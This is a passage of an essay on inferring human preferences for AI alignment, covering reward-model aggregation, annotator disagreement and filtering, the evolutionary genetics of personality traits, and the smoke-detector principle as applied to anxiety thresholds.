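Armstrong and Mindermann showed why simplicity cannot rule these explanations out. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Any explanation of Ruth, even the true one, must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, which sets a minimum length. The absurd explanations need little more than a record of that behaviour and a line or two of code, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that Ruth wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, also adds almost nothing to its length.

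A sensible explanation also has to include how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors needs many such details, which the behaviour alone does not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue for this conjecture informally, and their proofs about the absurd explanations depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But even if the sensible explanation were just as short, simplicity would not favour it over its reverse.

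People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. An AI could use such assumptions too, but they are not fully shared, which is a problem for unusual people. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known gambling puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A judgment that Ruth is biased therefore partly reflects the judge, including the judge's temperament, so a bold modeller may see an error in refusals that a cautious one finds sensible.

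### The voting rule inside a reward model

The 80–20 example involves hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is the obvious example, but mood, the day of the week and how the rater interprets the instructions also count.

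Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns from their ratings to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant leaves each of 80 richer students worse off by 1 unit of value and each of 20 poorer students better off by 10. The net gain is 120 units, but an answer that mentions the grant would still lose by 80 votes to 20, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

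With more than two answers, pooled training is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned rewards rank answers by their average win rate against the others. This holds if developers choose the pairs to compare at random, collect unlimited data and use a sufficiently flexible reward model.

The Borda count does not always favour the majority. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. If these are the only answers, A wins. Now add C, a slightly worse copy of B, so that the 60 rank the answers A, B, C and the 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B wins even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman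 and colleagues, 2024) points out this sensitivity to near-copies and notes that chatbots may often produce very similar answers. The answers a chatbot happens to generate can therefore affect whose preference it follows.

Pooling is harmless under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden differences shift each answer's value by an amount drawn independently from the same, reasonably ordinary distribution, training on pooled comparisons ranks the answers by their average value. Random slips of attention might fit this description, but temperament probably doesn't, because someone who dislikes risk will mark down all the risky answers. Without such a condition, even unlimited comparisons may fail to reveal which answer has the highest average value.

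Their proposed method predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The text of the answers accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in predicted scores when the researchers used one kind of judgment at a time, depending on the kind, but only 53% when they mixed the two without labels. The method had detected that something was missing, but it could not distinguish differences in values from irrational mistakes, since their definition of hidden context covers both.

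### What developers remove on purpose

Some differences between people disappear from the data before anyone fits a model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI used four criteria to choose its data labellers, one of which was agreement with its own researchers. This helps when labellers are judging whether an answer follows instructions, but when they are judging whether it is tactful or reckless, it selects people who judge these things as the researchers do.

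Filters applied afterwards can have a similar effect. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every answer has a true score that actual ratings may differ from. It lists subjective bias as a source of noise, alongside fatigue and inattention. Its method excludes from training a chosen fraction of the ratings that conflict most with the ratings of similar answers. In the 80–20 example, a developer who excluded 23% of the choices might remove every vote for B, and the remaining data would look almost perfectly consistent.

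To show how common noise is, Pan and colleagues ran software that looks for probable labelling mistakes. It flagged 39% of the ratings in HH-RLHF, a large public dataset, and 48% of those in another, SHP. But HH-RLHF mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. A refusal to answer a dangerous question may win on one criterion and lose on the other, so some of the flagged ratings may be correct judgments made on different criteria. Some of the rest surely come from random clicking, and a reward model would be better without them. But the software flags ratings that do not fit the pattern, and these can come from careless raters or from raters with unusual preferences.

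*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) suggests that removing disagreement can make training less effective even by the developers' own standards. The study compared five ways of handling disagreement when training a language model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, and averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229. Majority vote lowered it by 0.158, little more than the 0.146 from picking one rating at random. Keeping only the cases on which everyone agreed lowered it by 0.039. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping everything, so the main loss came from discarding ratings, perhaps partly because that left less data to learn from. Developers want a single outcome on toxicity, so the result doesn't show that averaging respects differences in what people want.

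Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should correct people's feedback for known biases. Such a correction assumes that the bias hides people's "true" values, and they question whether those values are real. They also worry that a correction might remove valuable information, or that someone could use it as an excuse to drop inconvenient feedback. They raise these as open questions and give no example of such abuse. Still, a company that wanted a bolder assistant could call cautious people's ratings biased, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no one could refute that claim from behaviour alone.

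### Do annotators disagree or misread?

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines disagreement among annotators, the people who label data for AI systems. It uses HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on almost half of the training posts and on 950 of the test posts. In 405 of those 950, nobody chose "normal", so the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

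This pattern suggests that annotators set different thresholds for hatred. To test whether some had instead misread the posts, Muhumuza and colleagues used a record of the words each annotator had highlighted as the reason for a label. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. This overlap was above one half for 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, and some of those pairs had highlighted exactly the same words.

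People who disagree while pointing to the same words are probably not just inattentive, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Pairs who agreed on the label overlapped no more in the words they highlighted than pairs who disagreed. Two annotators may also highlight the same slur even if one of them has missed that the writer was quoting someone else. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three annotators per post, they cannot tell whether someone outvoted two to one has a different threshold or misread the post.

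The choice of label also affects the system's confidence. On posts at the border between hateful and offensive, a model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 71% in its wrong answers, compared with 50% for a model with a separate output for each annotator. The second model was no better at predicting the majority's label on disputed posts, which is unsurprising, since the majority's label on such posts is one of several that annotators gave.

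Few datasets let researchers link disagreement to personality or psychiatric condition. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists what various datasets record about their annotators, commonly age, gender, education and country. One dataset, crowd-enVENT, includes Big Five scores and current emotional state, but its annotators judged emotions in descriptions of events, not AI answers. PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings of language models, records religion and familiarity with the technology but not temperament. Ruth's anxiety is therefore hidden context for most developers, because their data doesn't record it.

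Research on autism comes closest to filling this gap. In *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) had nine trained annotators judge whether sentences from Reddit were demeaning to autistic people, with three annotators for each sentence. Their agreement score was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At least three of the nine described themselves as neurodivergent. The researchers published every label but kept the annotators' identities private, so nobody can use the dataset to compare neurodivergent annotators with the others. Some of the disagreement had a more ordinary source, because annotators who finished soon after the training session agreed more with one another.

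In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), the annotators of these sentences also took tests of autistic traits, attitudes to autism and implicit bias. Later work used such scores to give extra weight to annotators who were autistic or more accepting of autism. It found that majority vote underrepresents the views of people close to the autistic community. Weighting for both at once cannot show how much of the difference comes from being autistic and how much from opinions about autism.

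Autistic people do not all judge alike either. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), two autistic adults independently labelled 100 of the sentences and disagreed on 52, about as many as if they had chosen between the two possible labels at random. Two people are far too few for a conclusion about autism, but a developer who marked people as autistic in the data and treated them as interchangeable would have misdescribed at least one of these two. There still seems to be no direct comparison of how autistic and non-autistic people rate AI answers.

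### Ratings with no preference behind them

An unusual rating may reflect an unusual preference, but some ratings reflect no preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research showing that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study of political attitudes, some respondents gave nearly random answers when asked the same question months apart.

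Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user types "Hello" and the chatbot says hi and offers to help. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real attitude and another 14 were preferences constructed on the spot. One annotator rated a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which came to mind.

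In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the wording of a request also affected how harmful people rated it. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing. When two requests had equivalent meanings, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. An AI that learned a "value" from such a pair would be learning a reaction to phrasing. However, 71% of paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points.

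These findings are a serious objection to preserving all disagreement. We can respect the person who rated a greeting 10, 50 and 100 without treating each rating as a separate preference. But deciding which ratings don't express a preference takes judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues relied partly on whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, and they thought a greeting did not. Someone who dislikes chatbots that imitate human friendliness might disagree, though this would explain a steady 10 and not the jump to 100. The researchers' sorting therefore depends on the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

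Removing inconsistent raters also changes the values that remain. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as more harmful by 13 points on average. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency distorts the results toward permissiveness. Part of the link could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Lenient people may also find these questions harder because they see more to say on both sides. Excluding them would then make the AI stricter by removing people who are ambivalent.

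Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological or behavioural variables predicted who was inconsistent, and found that they explained little or nothing, though the data could not rule out small effects. In this dataset, at least, filtering for consistency does not seem to indirectly exclude people with a particular kind of personality. This result does not extend to filters based on disagreement with the majority, like Pan and colleagues', because perfectly consistent people can fail them.

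### Which data could tell them apart

Asking people the same question again is the simplest way to distinguish a stable minority from noise. In the 80–20 example, someone who chooses one answer 95% of the time would answer the same way twice with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%. If everyone instead chose A 77% of the time, the figure would be 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%. A few hundred repeated questions would distinguish these cases, even with only two answers from each person. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people rarely rate the same item twice in the most widely used datasets.

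The developer should spread the repeats over different days and record the conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that a rater's judgments may change with working conditions, and distinguishes this from stable differences between raters. If Tom is cautious only at the end of a long shift, he may just be tired. If his caution comes and goes with his mood over months, the developer has learned something about Tom that an average would hide.

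Comparing one person's answers to several related items can help distinguish a different threshold from an error. Suppose most people agree that three posts run from mild to vicious. One annotator calls only the worst post hateful, another the worst two, and a third all three. Each has drawn the line at a different point on the same scale. An annotator who calls the mildest post hateful and the worst one only offensive either has misread something or is using a different scale. HateXplain could support a test like this, since 106 of its annotators labelled at least 50 posts each.

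None of these checks would detect annotators who consistently interpret the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues explain, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same ratings every time they repeated the task. If developers mistake this for a clash of values, they may build two chatbots when they needed clearer instructions for annotators.

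Asking people for their reasons can reveal such misunderstandings. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) showed 21 people a simulated farm where four agents each owned an orchard, and asked whether one agent was behaving respectfully and why. A chatbot guessed which features of the agent's behaviour mattered to each person, such as keeping to its own orchard, and suggested others, such as picking up rubbish. People could then revise their answers. Their definitions of respect varied widely, and the system predicted their individual judgments better than simpler methods did. The suggestions might have created some of the preferences they seemed to uncover, so a careful study would check whether people gave the same reasons a week later without prompting.

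The way a person gives reasons may be stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats how each annotator explains a label as a lasting trait that a model can learn. If two annotators consistently choose different labels and give different, coherent reasons, carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

A person can choose consistently, give good reasons, and still be making an error. The smoker who wants to quit may explain accurately, every time, that he craves nicotine. Ruth might refuse the gamble on every repeat, explain each time that she can't bear the uncertainty, and wish that she could. To learn whether she wishes this, someone would have to ask her what she thinks of her own caution, and ask again when she is calm.

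## Why do personality differences persist, and are they trade-offs?

People still differ greatly in caution after thousands of generations of natural selection, and the reason affects how a modeller should correct Ruth, if he corrects her at all. Ruth can tell him whether she wants to be cautious, but not why these differences persist. Harmful mutations may have made her anxious, and a calmer Ruth could then be the same in every other way. Or her anxiety may help her notice danger early, so a calmer Ruth would also notice less.

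In *The evolutionary genetics of personality* (2007), the psychologists Penke, Denissen and Miller compared the main explanations of heritable differences and worked out what evidence would support each. The simplest is neutral drift, in which the differences affect reproduction so little that chance decides which gene variants spread. This usually happens when a variant changes its carriers' number of offspring by a fraction smaller than about 1/(2N), where N is the size of the breeding population. For a population of 10,000, that is one part in 20,000. Bailey, Walker and colleagues, in *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* (2013), consider neutrality unlikely because personality correlates with lifespan and number of sexual partners. But many variants influence each trait, so a trait can have a large effect on reproduction even if each variant has very little.

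Under mutation–selection balance, new harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes them. Suppose one copy of a gene in 100,000 acquires a harmful mutation in each generation, and the mutation reduces its carriers' offspring by 1%. The mutation then settles at a frequency of about 0.00001/0.01, or one copy in a thousand. That is negligible for one gene, but everyone has two copies of each gene, so if a thousand such genes affect how calm people are, the average person carries two of these mutations. About one person in seven carries none, and about one in seven carries four or more. People would keep differing in calmness even if the differences benefited no one.

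Selection can also favor different traits at different times and places. Suppose cautious people multiply by 3 in every generation, while bold people multiply by 4.5 in a good generation and by 2 in a bad one. After one good and one bad generation, both groups are nine times as large, so neither has gained on the other. Something similar happens in birds. *Fitness consequences of avian personalities in a fluctuating environment* (Dingemanse et al., 2004) found that quick and slow explorers among Dutch great tits survived better in different years, and that the pattern was opposite in males and females. The balance in the example is fragile, though. If bold people multiplied by only 4 in a good generation, they would grow eightfold over the two generations while cautious people grew ninefold, and the bold would eventually disappear. Differences between places protect variety better, because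 each type has somewhere to thrive.

### A minority that leaves everyone worse off

In frequency-dependent selection, a type's success depends on how common it is. The usual illustration is the hawk–dove game, which grew out of *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. Pairs of animals compete for a prize worth 2 units of reproductive success. Two doves never fight, and each gets 1 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two hawks fight until one is injured. The winner gains 2 and the injured hawk loses 10, so each averages −4.

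If p is the proportion of hawks, a hawk averages 2(1 − p) − 4p and a dove averages 1 − p. A lone hawk among doves gets 2 while the doves get about 1, so hawks spread. When half the animals are hawks, a hawk averages −1 and a dove 0.5, so hawks decline. The two types do equally well when hawks make up 20% of the population, and every animal then averages 0.8.

In a population of only doves, every animal would average 1.0. The hawks persist even though the animals would do better on average without them. A trait's long survival therefore doesn't show that a population needs it. Someone who wanted to keep the hawks in a model of what is good for the group would need another reason.

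The game doesn't show that animals inherit their types either. The averages are the same if every animal fights in a fifth of its encounters, or if upbringing turns a fifth of them into fighters. Tooby and Cosmides think complex alternative strategies must arise in ways like these, as when a female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on what she eats.

The explanations predict different patterns in genes and families. Inbreeding is a useful test because many harmful variants have little effect unless a person inherits a copy from each parent, which is more likely if the parents are related.

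| Explanation | Gene variants | Effect of inbreeding | Link with number of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral drift | Rare and common | No consistent direction | None |
| Mutation–selection balance | Many, mostly rare | Towards the less successful end of the trait | Fewer at one end |
| Selection that changes with time and place | Some remain common | No consistent direction | Differs between times, places or sexes |
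| Frequency-dependent selection | Some remain common | No consistent direction | Each type does best when rare |

### Nettle's account of the Big Five

The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle applied the idea of changing selection to human personality in *The evolution of personality variation in humans and other animals* (2006). He proposed that each of the Big Five traits involves a trade-off, with higher levels bringing both gains and losses, so that no single level is best everywhere.

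Extraverts find more mates and allies and explore more, but they run more physical risks and their families are less stable. Neurotic people watch for danger and may strive harder, but they are more prone to stress, depression and strained relationships. Openness makes people more creative, which can attract partners, but it also makes unusual beliefs and perhaps psychosis more likely. Conscientious people plan ahead and live longer, though they miss short-lived opportunities and can become rigid. Agreeable people understand others and make good partners, which also makes them easier to cheat and less likely to pursue their own advantage.

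A trade-off alone doesn't keep people different. Suppose a forager's alertness, x, has a benefit of Dx, where D is how dangerous the place is, and a harm of x² from worry and lost time. The net benefit, Dx − x², is greatest when x is D/2. If D were 1 everywhere, selection would favour an alertness of 0.5 in everyone. If some places have a D of 0.4 and others 1.6, the best levels are 0.2 and 0.8, and people who move between such places can go on differing. Selection is also weak near the best level. Where D is 1, someone with an alertness of 0.6 has a net benefit of 0.24, compared with the maximum of 0.25.

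Almost any trait has an advantage somewhere, so Nettle's account is informative only if researchers measure both the gains and the losses. Nettle (2005) had already tried to do this for extraversion by surveying British adults. More extraverted people had had more sexual partners but were also more likely to have been hospitalized for an accident or illness. Extraverted women were more likely to expose their children to a stepparent, though Nettle found no direct evidence that extraverts put less effort into parenting. Numbers of partners and hospital stays are only indirect measures of reproductive success, especially in a country where most people use contraception.

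### Who has more children?

Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in societies where people have large families. In *Personality and reproductive success in a high-fertility human population* (2010), Alvergne, Jokela and Lummaa studied villagers in rural Senegal, where men may have several wives. Extraverted men had higher status, more wives and more children. According to Bailey and colleagues, the correlation between extraversion and number of children was 0.27. Because the questionnaire measured extraversion imprecisely, with a reliability of 0.55, they estimated that the true correlation was closer to 0.27/√0.55, or 0.36.

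Among the Senegalese women, the more neurotic had more children, but in the lower social class their children were less well nourished. Women with intermediate neuroticism did best overall. This pattern is close to the trade-off Nettle proposed. However, the researchers measured the women's personality after they had become mothers, and having many children to feed on little money might make anyone more anxious.

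*The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes* (2025) avoids that problem for men. It followed Swedish men born between 1963 and 1979, using personality scores from when they were 17 to 20. By age 39 or later, men with the lowest scores for social maturity had 0.20 fewer children than men who scored 3. Adjusting for income and education reduced the gap to 0.09, about 5% of the average of 1.73 children. The results for emotional stability, roughly the opposite of neuroticism, were similar, and comparing brothers made little difference. In modern Sweden, anxious men seem to have slightly fewer children, partly because they earn less or leave education earlier.

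Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Fitness of Personality Traits in a Small-Scale Subsistence Society*, looked for drawbacks as well as benefits among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. In a sample of 215 men, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted had, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation more surviving children. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.) The children of extraverted men were no more likely to die before age 15. The researchers found no added harm to health, but they did find more conflicts among men.

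These results fit only part of Nettle's account. UC Santa Barbara's *Studying the Evolutionary Benefit of Personality Traits* reports that people with higher levels of extraversion and several other traits tended to have more children than people with middling levels. Among women, though, the pattern depended on where they lived, and Gurven argues that such differences between sexes and regions may help maintain variation.

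A simple calculation supports him. Gurven and colleagues estimated the heritability of extraversion at 60% among the Tsimane. Suppose that parents, counted once for each child, are 0.1 standard deviations more extraverted than the average adult. The next generation's average should then rise by about 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06 standard deviations. After 50 generations, the average person would be 3 standard deviations more extraverted, beyond almost anyone alive now. Either selection has often changed direction, or something else, such as new mutations, has offset it. The same selection pressure on neuroticism, which they estimated to be only 8% heritable, would move the average by less than half a standard deviation in that time.

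The evidence from the Ache of Paraguay, who hunted and gathered full-time until the 1970s, is weaker. An anthropologist who had worked with them for over 30 years rated the personalities of 66 men. Bailey and colleagues found that men one standard deviation more extraverted had about 0.57 more children, but this was significant only if they tested for an effect in the direction they expected. None of their 12 tests linking personality to number of children passed the usual two-sided threshold. The men's own ratings of their extraversion were unrelated to the anthropologist's. Bailey and colleagues admit that the anthropologist might unconsciously have judged fathers of large families to be more outgoing.

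Findings conflict most on openness. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, cite evidence from two American samples that more open people have larger families. *Individual and Environmental Predictors of Age of First Intercourse* cites the opposite finding. *Geographic Variation in Personality is Associated With Fertility Across the United States* reports that states with more open residents have lower fertility, but we can't tell from a state's average which residents have the children. Selection on openness may differ between groups, or some of these links may be due to chance.

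### What genetic studies show

The best-known genetic test favours mutation–selection balance. Verweij, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality*, analysed the DNA of more than 8,000 people who had answered a questionnaire measuring four dimensions of personality. Twin, family and adoption studies suggest that about 30% of the variation in such traits is associated with genetic differences. Common variants accounted for only 7.2% of the variation on average, about a quarter of the genetic share. The rest of that share presumably comes from rare variants, as mutation–selection balance predicts, or from combinations of genes.

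Verweij and colleagues also found that people with more inbreeding among their distant ancestors had less socially desirable scores on three of the four dimensions. They sought less novelty, depended less on social rewards and avoided harm more. If this result is right, some of Ruth's caution could come from mutations that reduced her ancestors' reproductive success.

Common variants also explain less than family studies would suggest for height and many other traits, so the shortfall isn't special to personality. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, found that common variants explained more of the variation in 5,011 adults, at 15% for neuroticism and 21% for openness. The standard errors were 8 percentage points, so the true figures could be much lower or higher. Socially desirable traits need not be the ones that help people reproduce,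 since a charming, reliable man may have fewer children than a reckless one.

Fieder and Huber repeated the inbreeding test on about 7,800 older Americans, most of whom had graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957 or were siblings of those graduates. They measured how much of each person's genome consists of long stretches where the copies from both parents match. People one standard deviation higher on this measure scored, on average, 0.042 standard deviations lower on openness, 0.028 lower on agreeableness and 0.027 lower on conscientiousness. The effect on openness accounts for about 0.18% of the differences between people (0.042²). Neuroticism rose slightly with inbreeding, but not significantly on any of the five measures they used. The evidence that inbreeding makes people anxious is therefore weaker than the 2012 study suggested, although the two studies used different questionnaires.

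Even these small effects may have a social cause. Verweij, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), in *The Association of Genotype-Based Inbreeding Coefficient*, studied more than 5,000 people in northern Finland, where inbreeding varies more than usual. The correlation between inbreeding and household income was −0.083, but it shrank to −0.033 after they controlled for ancestry. They warn that such controls can also remove real effects of inbreeding. Fieder and Huber controlled for ancestry but not for education. People whose families stayed in isolated villages might have more inbreeding in their ancestry and also less schooling, and having less schooling might make them less open regardless of their genes.

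Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, instead favour balancing selection, which preserves several variants, whether because conditions change or because rarity helps. They conclude that most personality traits are neither neutral nor under steady selection in one direction. The fertility studies fit this view better than the inbreeding studies do. Mutations probably supply some of the variation in personality and changing conditions probably preserve some of it, but nobody yet knows how much. Frequency-dependent selection is the hardest explanation to test, because researchers would need many populations with different proportions of each type.

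### Do societies create personality types?

Genes and natural selection may not explain why traits combine as they do. *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, 2013) reports the first test of the five dimensions in a largely illiterate indigenous society, the Tsimane. The five did not appear. Two broad dimensions, which the researchers called prosociality and industriousness, fitted better. Industrious Tsimane were thorough and persevering, like conscientious people elsewhere, but they also tended to be energetic, relaxed and helpful, according to PsyPost's *Universal personality traits don't necessarily apply to isolated indigenous people*. Gurven suggests that people in small societies have few ways to succeed, and that these may require several abilities at once.

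Smaldino and colleagues (2019), in *Niche diversity can explain cross-cultural differences in personality structure*, generalized this into the hypothesis that people can develop more combinations of traits in societies with more social roles, and tested it with a computer model. A village might have only two roles, a leader who must be both outgoing and hard-working and a follower who need be neither. If people grow into their roles, the two traits always occur together, and a psychologist would find one dimension of personality. A city might also employ quiet, hard-working accountants and outgoing, easygoing entertainers. If all four roles were equally common, we couldn't predict how hard people worked from how outgoing they were, and the psychologist would find two dimensions.

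*Niche Diversity Predicts Personality Structure Across 115 Nations* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and colleagues, 2022) tested the hypothesis on 685,089 people. In countries with more varied roles, personality traits were less closely correlated and formed more separate dimensions. But people in these countries did not consistently vary more on each trait. A complex society may therefore let people combine traits in more ways without making extreme extraverts or worriers more common.

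A poor questionnaire could produce the same pattern. Bailey and colleagues found that the five dimensions fitted the Ache's own answers badly too, but they suspected the rating scale. Many participants used only part of the five-point scale, and answers to items with opposite meanings were sometimes positively correlated. Someone who agrees with nearly every description will seem sociable, hard-working and anxious at once. Durkee and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the questionnaire worked across countries, which makes this explanation less likely for their results. But they compared countries at a single point in time, so wealth or schooling could affect both the variety of roles and the structure of personality.

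If the hypothesis is right, a model of a generic human whose traits combine as they do in rich countries would misrepresent people elsewhere. For example, the model would give no reason to expect a hardworking Tsimane farmer to be helpful as well.

### What an average or healthy profile would change

Extraversion has the best-measured benefits and drawbacks, although researchers found most of the benefits in men, and the drawbacks vary between societies. The main evidence that neuroticism involves a reproductive trade-off comes from the Senegalese women. The trade-offs that Nettle proposed for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness are plausible but have much less direct support. A modeller therefore lacks the evidence to defend all five traits as evolved specializations or to dismiss them all as damage.

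A model that sets everyone to the average would describe very few people. If the Big Five traits were independent and normally distributed, about 38% of people would be within half a standard deviation of the average on any one trait, but only 0.38⁵, or about 0.8%, would be that close on all five. A "healthy" profile, with low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits, would also be rare. Even if "low" and "high" meant only below and above average, one person in 32 would fit it.

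The effect of changing one trait can also depend on a person's other traits. In *Personality and reproductive fitness* (1990), Eaves, Martin and colleagues studied women past childbearing age. Women who were extraverted and calm or introverted and anxious had the most children, while those who were extraverted and anxious or introverted and calm had fewer. Averaging the two most fertile types gives a woman who is middling on both traits and belongs to neither type. A modeller who made an introverted, anxious woman calmer but no less introverted would move her from one of the most fertile combinations to one of the least, although fertility is not a measure of what she values.

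The same applies to Ruth if her anxiety involves a trade-off. In the foraging example, someone with an alertness of 0.8 gets 0.64 in a dangerous place, while someone with the "healthy" 0.2 gets 0.28. In a safe place, the more alert person gets −0.32 and the less alert person gets 0.04. A modeller who asks what a calmer Ruth would choose therefore has to decide how dangerous her surroundings are, and whether the calmer Ruth would still notice the dangers that the real Ruth wants to avoid.

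## Are anxiety and low mood errors or useful defences?

Everyone can feel anxious or low, but some people feel this way more easily than others. Making Ruth calmer means raising her threshold for these feelings, and a modeller who calls this a correction needs some idea of where the threshold should be. Nesse's work on the body's defences provides one. Fear, pain, coughing and vomiting are unpleasant and use up energy, but they can prevent much worse harm.

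### The smoke-detector principle

Suppose a forager hears a rustle that might be a lion. A forager who runs loses C whether or not there is a lion, and one who stays loses H if there is one. If the chance of a lion is p, the average loss from staying is p × H. Running is better when p × H is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/H. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives this rule for a response that protects completely.

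If running from a rustle uses 200 calories and an injury from a lion does harm equivalent to losing 20,000, a forager breaks even by running when the chance of a lion is 200/20,000, or 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 alarms are false on average. At 2%, running from 100 rustles uses 20,000 calories, while staying loses 40,000 on average, even though 98 of the alarms are false. If running prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double. As Johnson (2013) explains, engineers set smoke alarms on the same principle. They accept alarms over burnt toast because missing a real fire would be much worse.

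The figure of 99 in 100 applies only to rustles at the threshold. Other sounds more clearly come from lions, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all flights. *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* works out several cases in which dangerous and harmless sounds partly overlap. If the two are equally common and an injury is ten times as bad as running, 37% of flights are false alarms. If an injury is 1,000 times as bad, the share is 50%, and it rises to 89% if only one sound in ten is also dangerous. These figures only illustrate the principle, because Nesse found no data on how well real animals tell danger from noise.

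### What a threshold can reveal

Suppose Ruth leaves a footpath whenever she meets a loose dog that has a 1% chance of attacking. If a modeller assumes that leaving needlessly is as bad as staying and being bitten, he will expect a rational walker to leave only when an attack is more likely than not. Ruth then seems to leave at a fiftieth of the risk that would justify it, and he attributes her behaviour to an irrational fear of dogs or, if he uses the Boltzmann rule, to noise.

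But different mistakes are rarely equally bad, as Johnson points out. If we don't assume they are, Ruth's threshold is evidence of how bad she thinks a bite would be. Leaving the path at 1% implies she considers a bite 100 times as bad as leaving, while a neighbour who leaves at 5% considers it 20 times as bad. Setting both thresholds to 50% erases this difference, and an assistant that planned Ruth's walks accordingly could expose her to 50 times the risk she accepts.

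Her threshold may also reflect how likely she thinks dogs are to attack. In *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026) asked two groups of Turkish-speaking students how likely they thought 12 good and 12 bad events were. Students with more severe anxious or depressive symptoms gave relatively higher probabilities to the bad events. If Ruth thinks the chance of an attack is 10% when it is really 1%, she may consider a bite only ten times as bad as leaving. Better information would change her behaviour without changing her values. Her walks look the same either way, so the modeller has to ask her how likely she thinks an attack is.

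Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, object that the usual rule treats each decision as if it were the only one. They modelled an animal that uses one unit of food at each step and finds two if it forages. It dies if it runs out of food or forages while a predator is near, and it must store ten units to reproduce. When they raised the chance of a predator from 5% to 20%, the best policy was to flee less readily, because an animal that hides now has to eat later, when the danger will be just as great. Hiding makes more sense if the danger is likely to pass soon.

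In the same model, an animal with plenty of food should flee sooner than a hungry one. Two people who dread injury equally may therefore behave differently because one has savings and the other needs money for rent. The result also weakens the assumption that people should always be more anxious in more dangerous places.

A threshold that was ideal for reproduction might still be wrong for Ruth. A retreat that burns 200 calories may also spoil her afternoon and leave her shaking for an hour. If the whole experience is as bad for her as losing 2,000 calories, and a bite is still as bad as losing 20,000, then the right threshold for her is a 10% chance of a bite. Her alarm would then be going off at a 1% chance, a tenth of the level that suits her.

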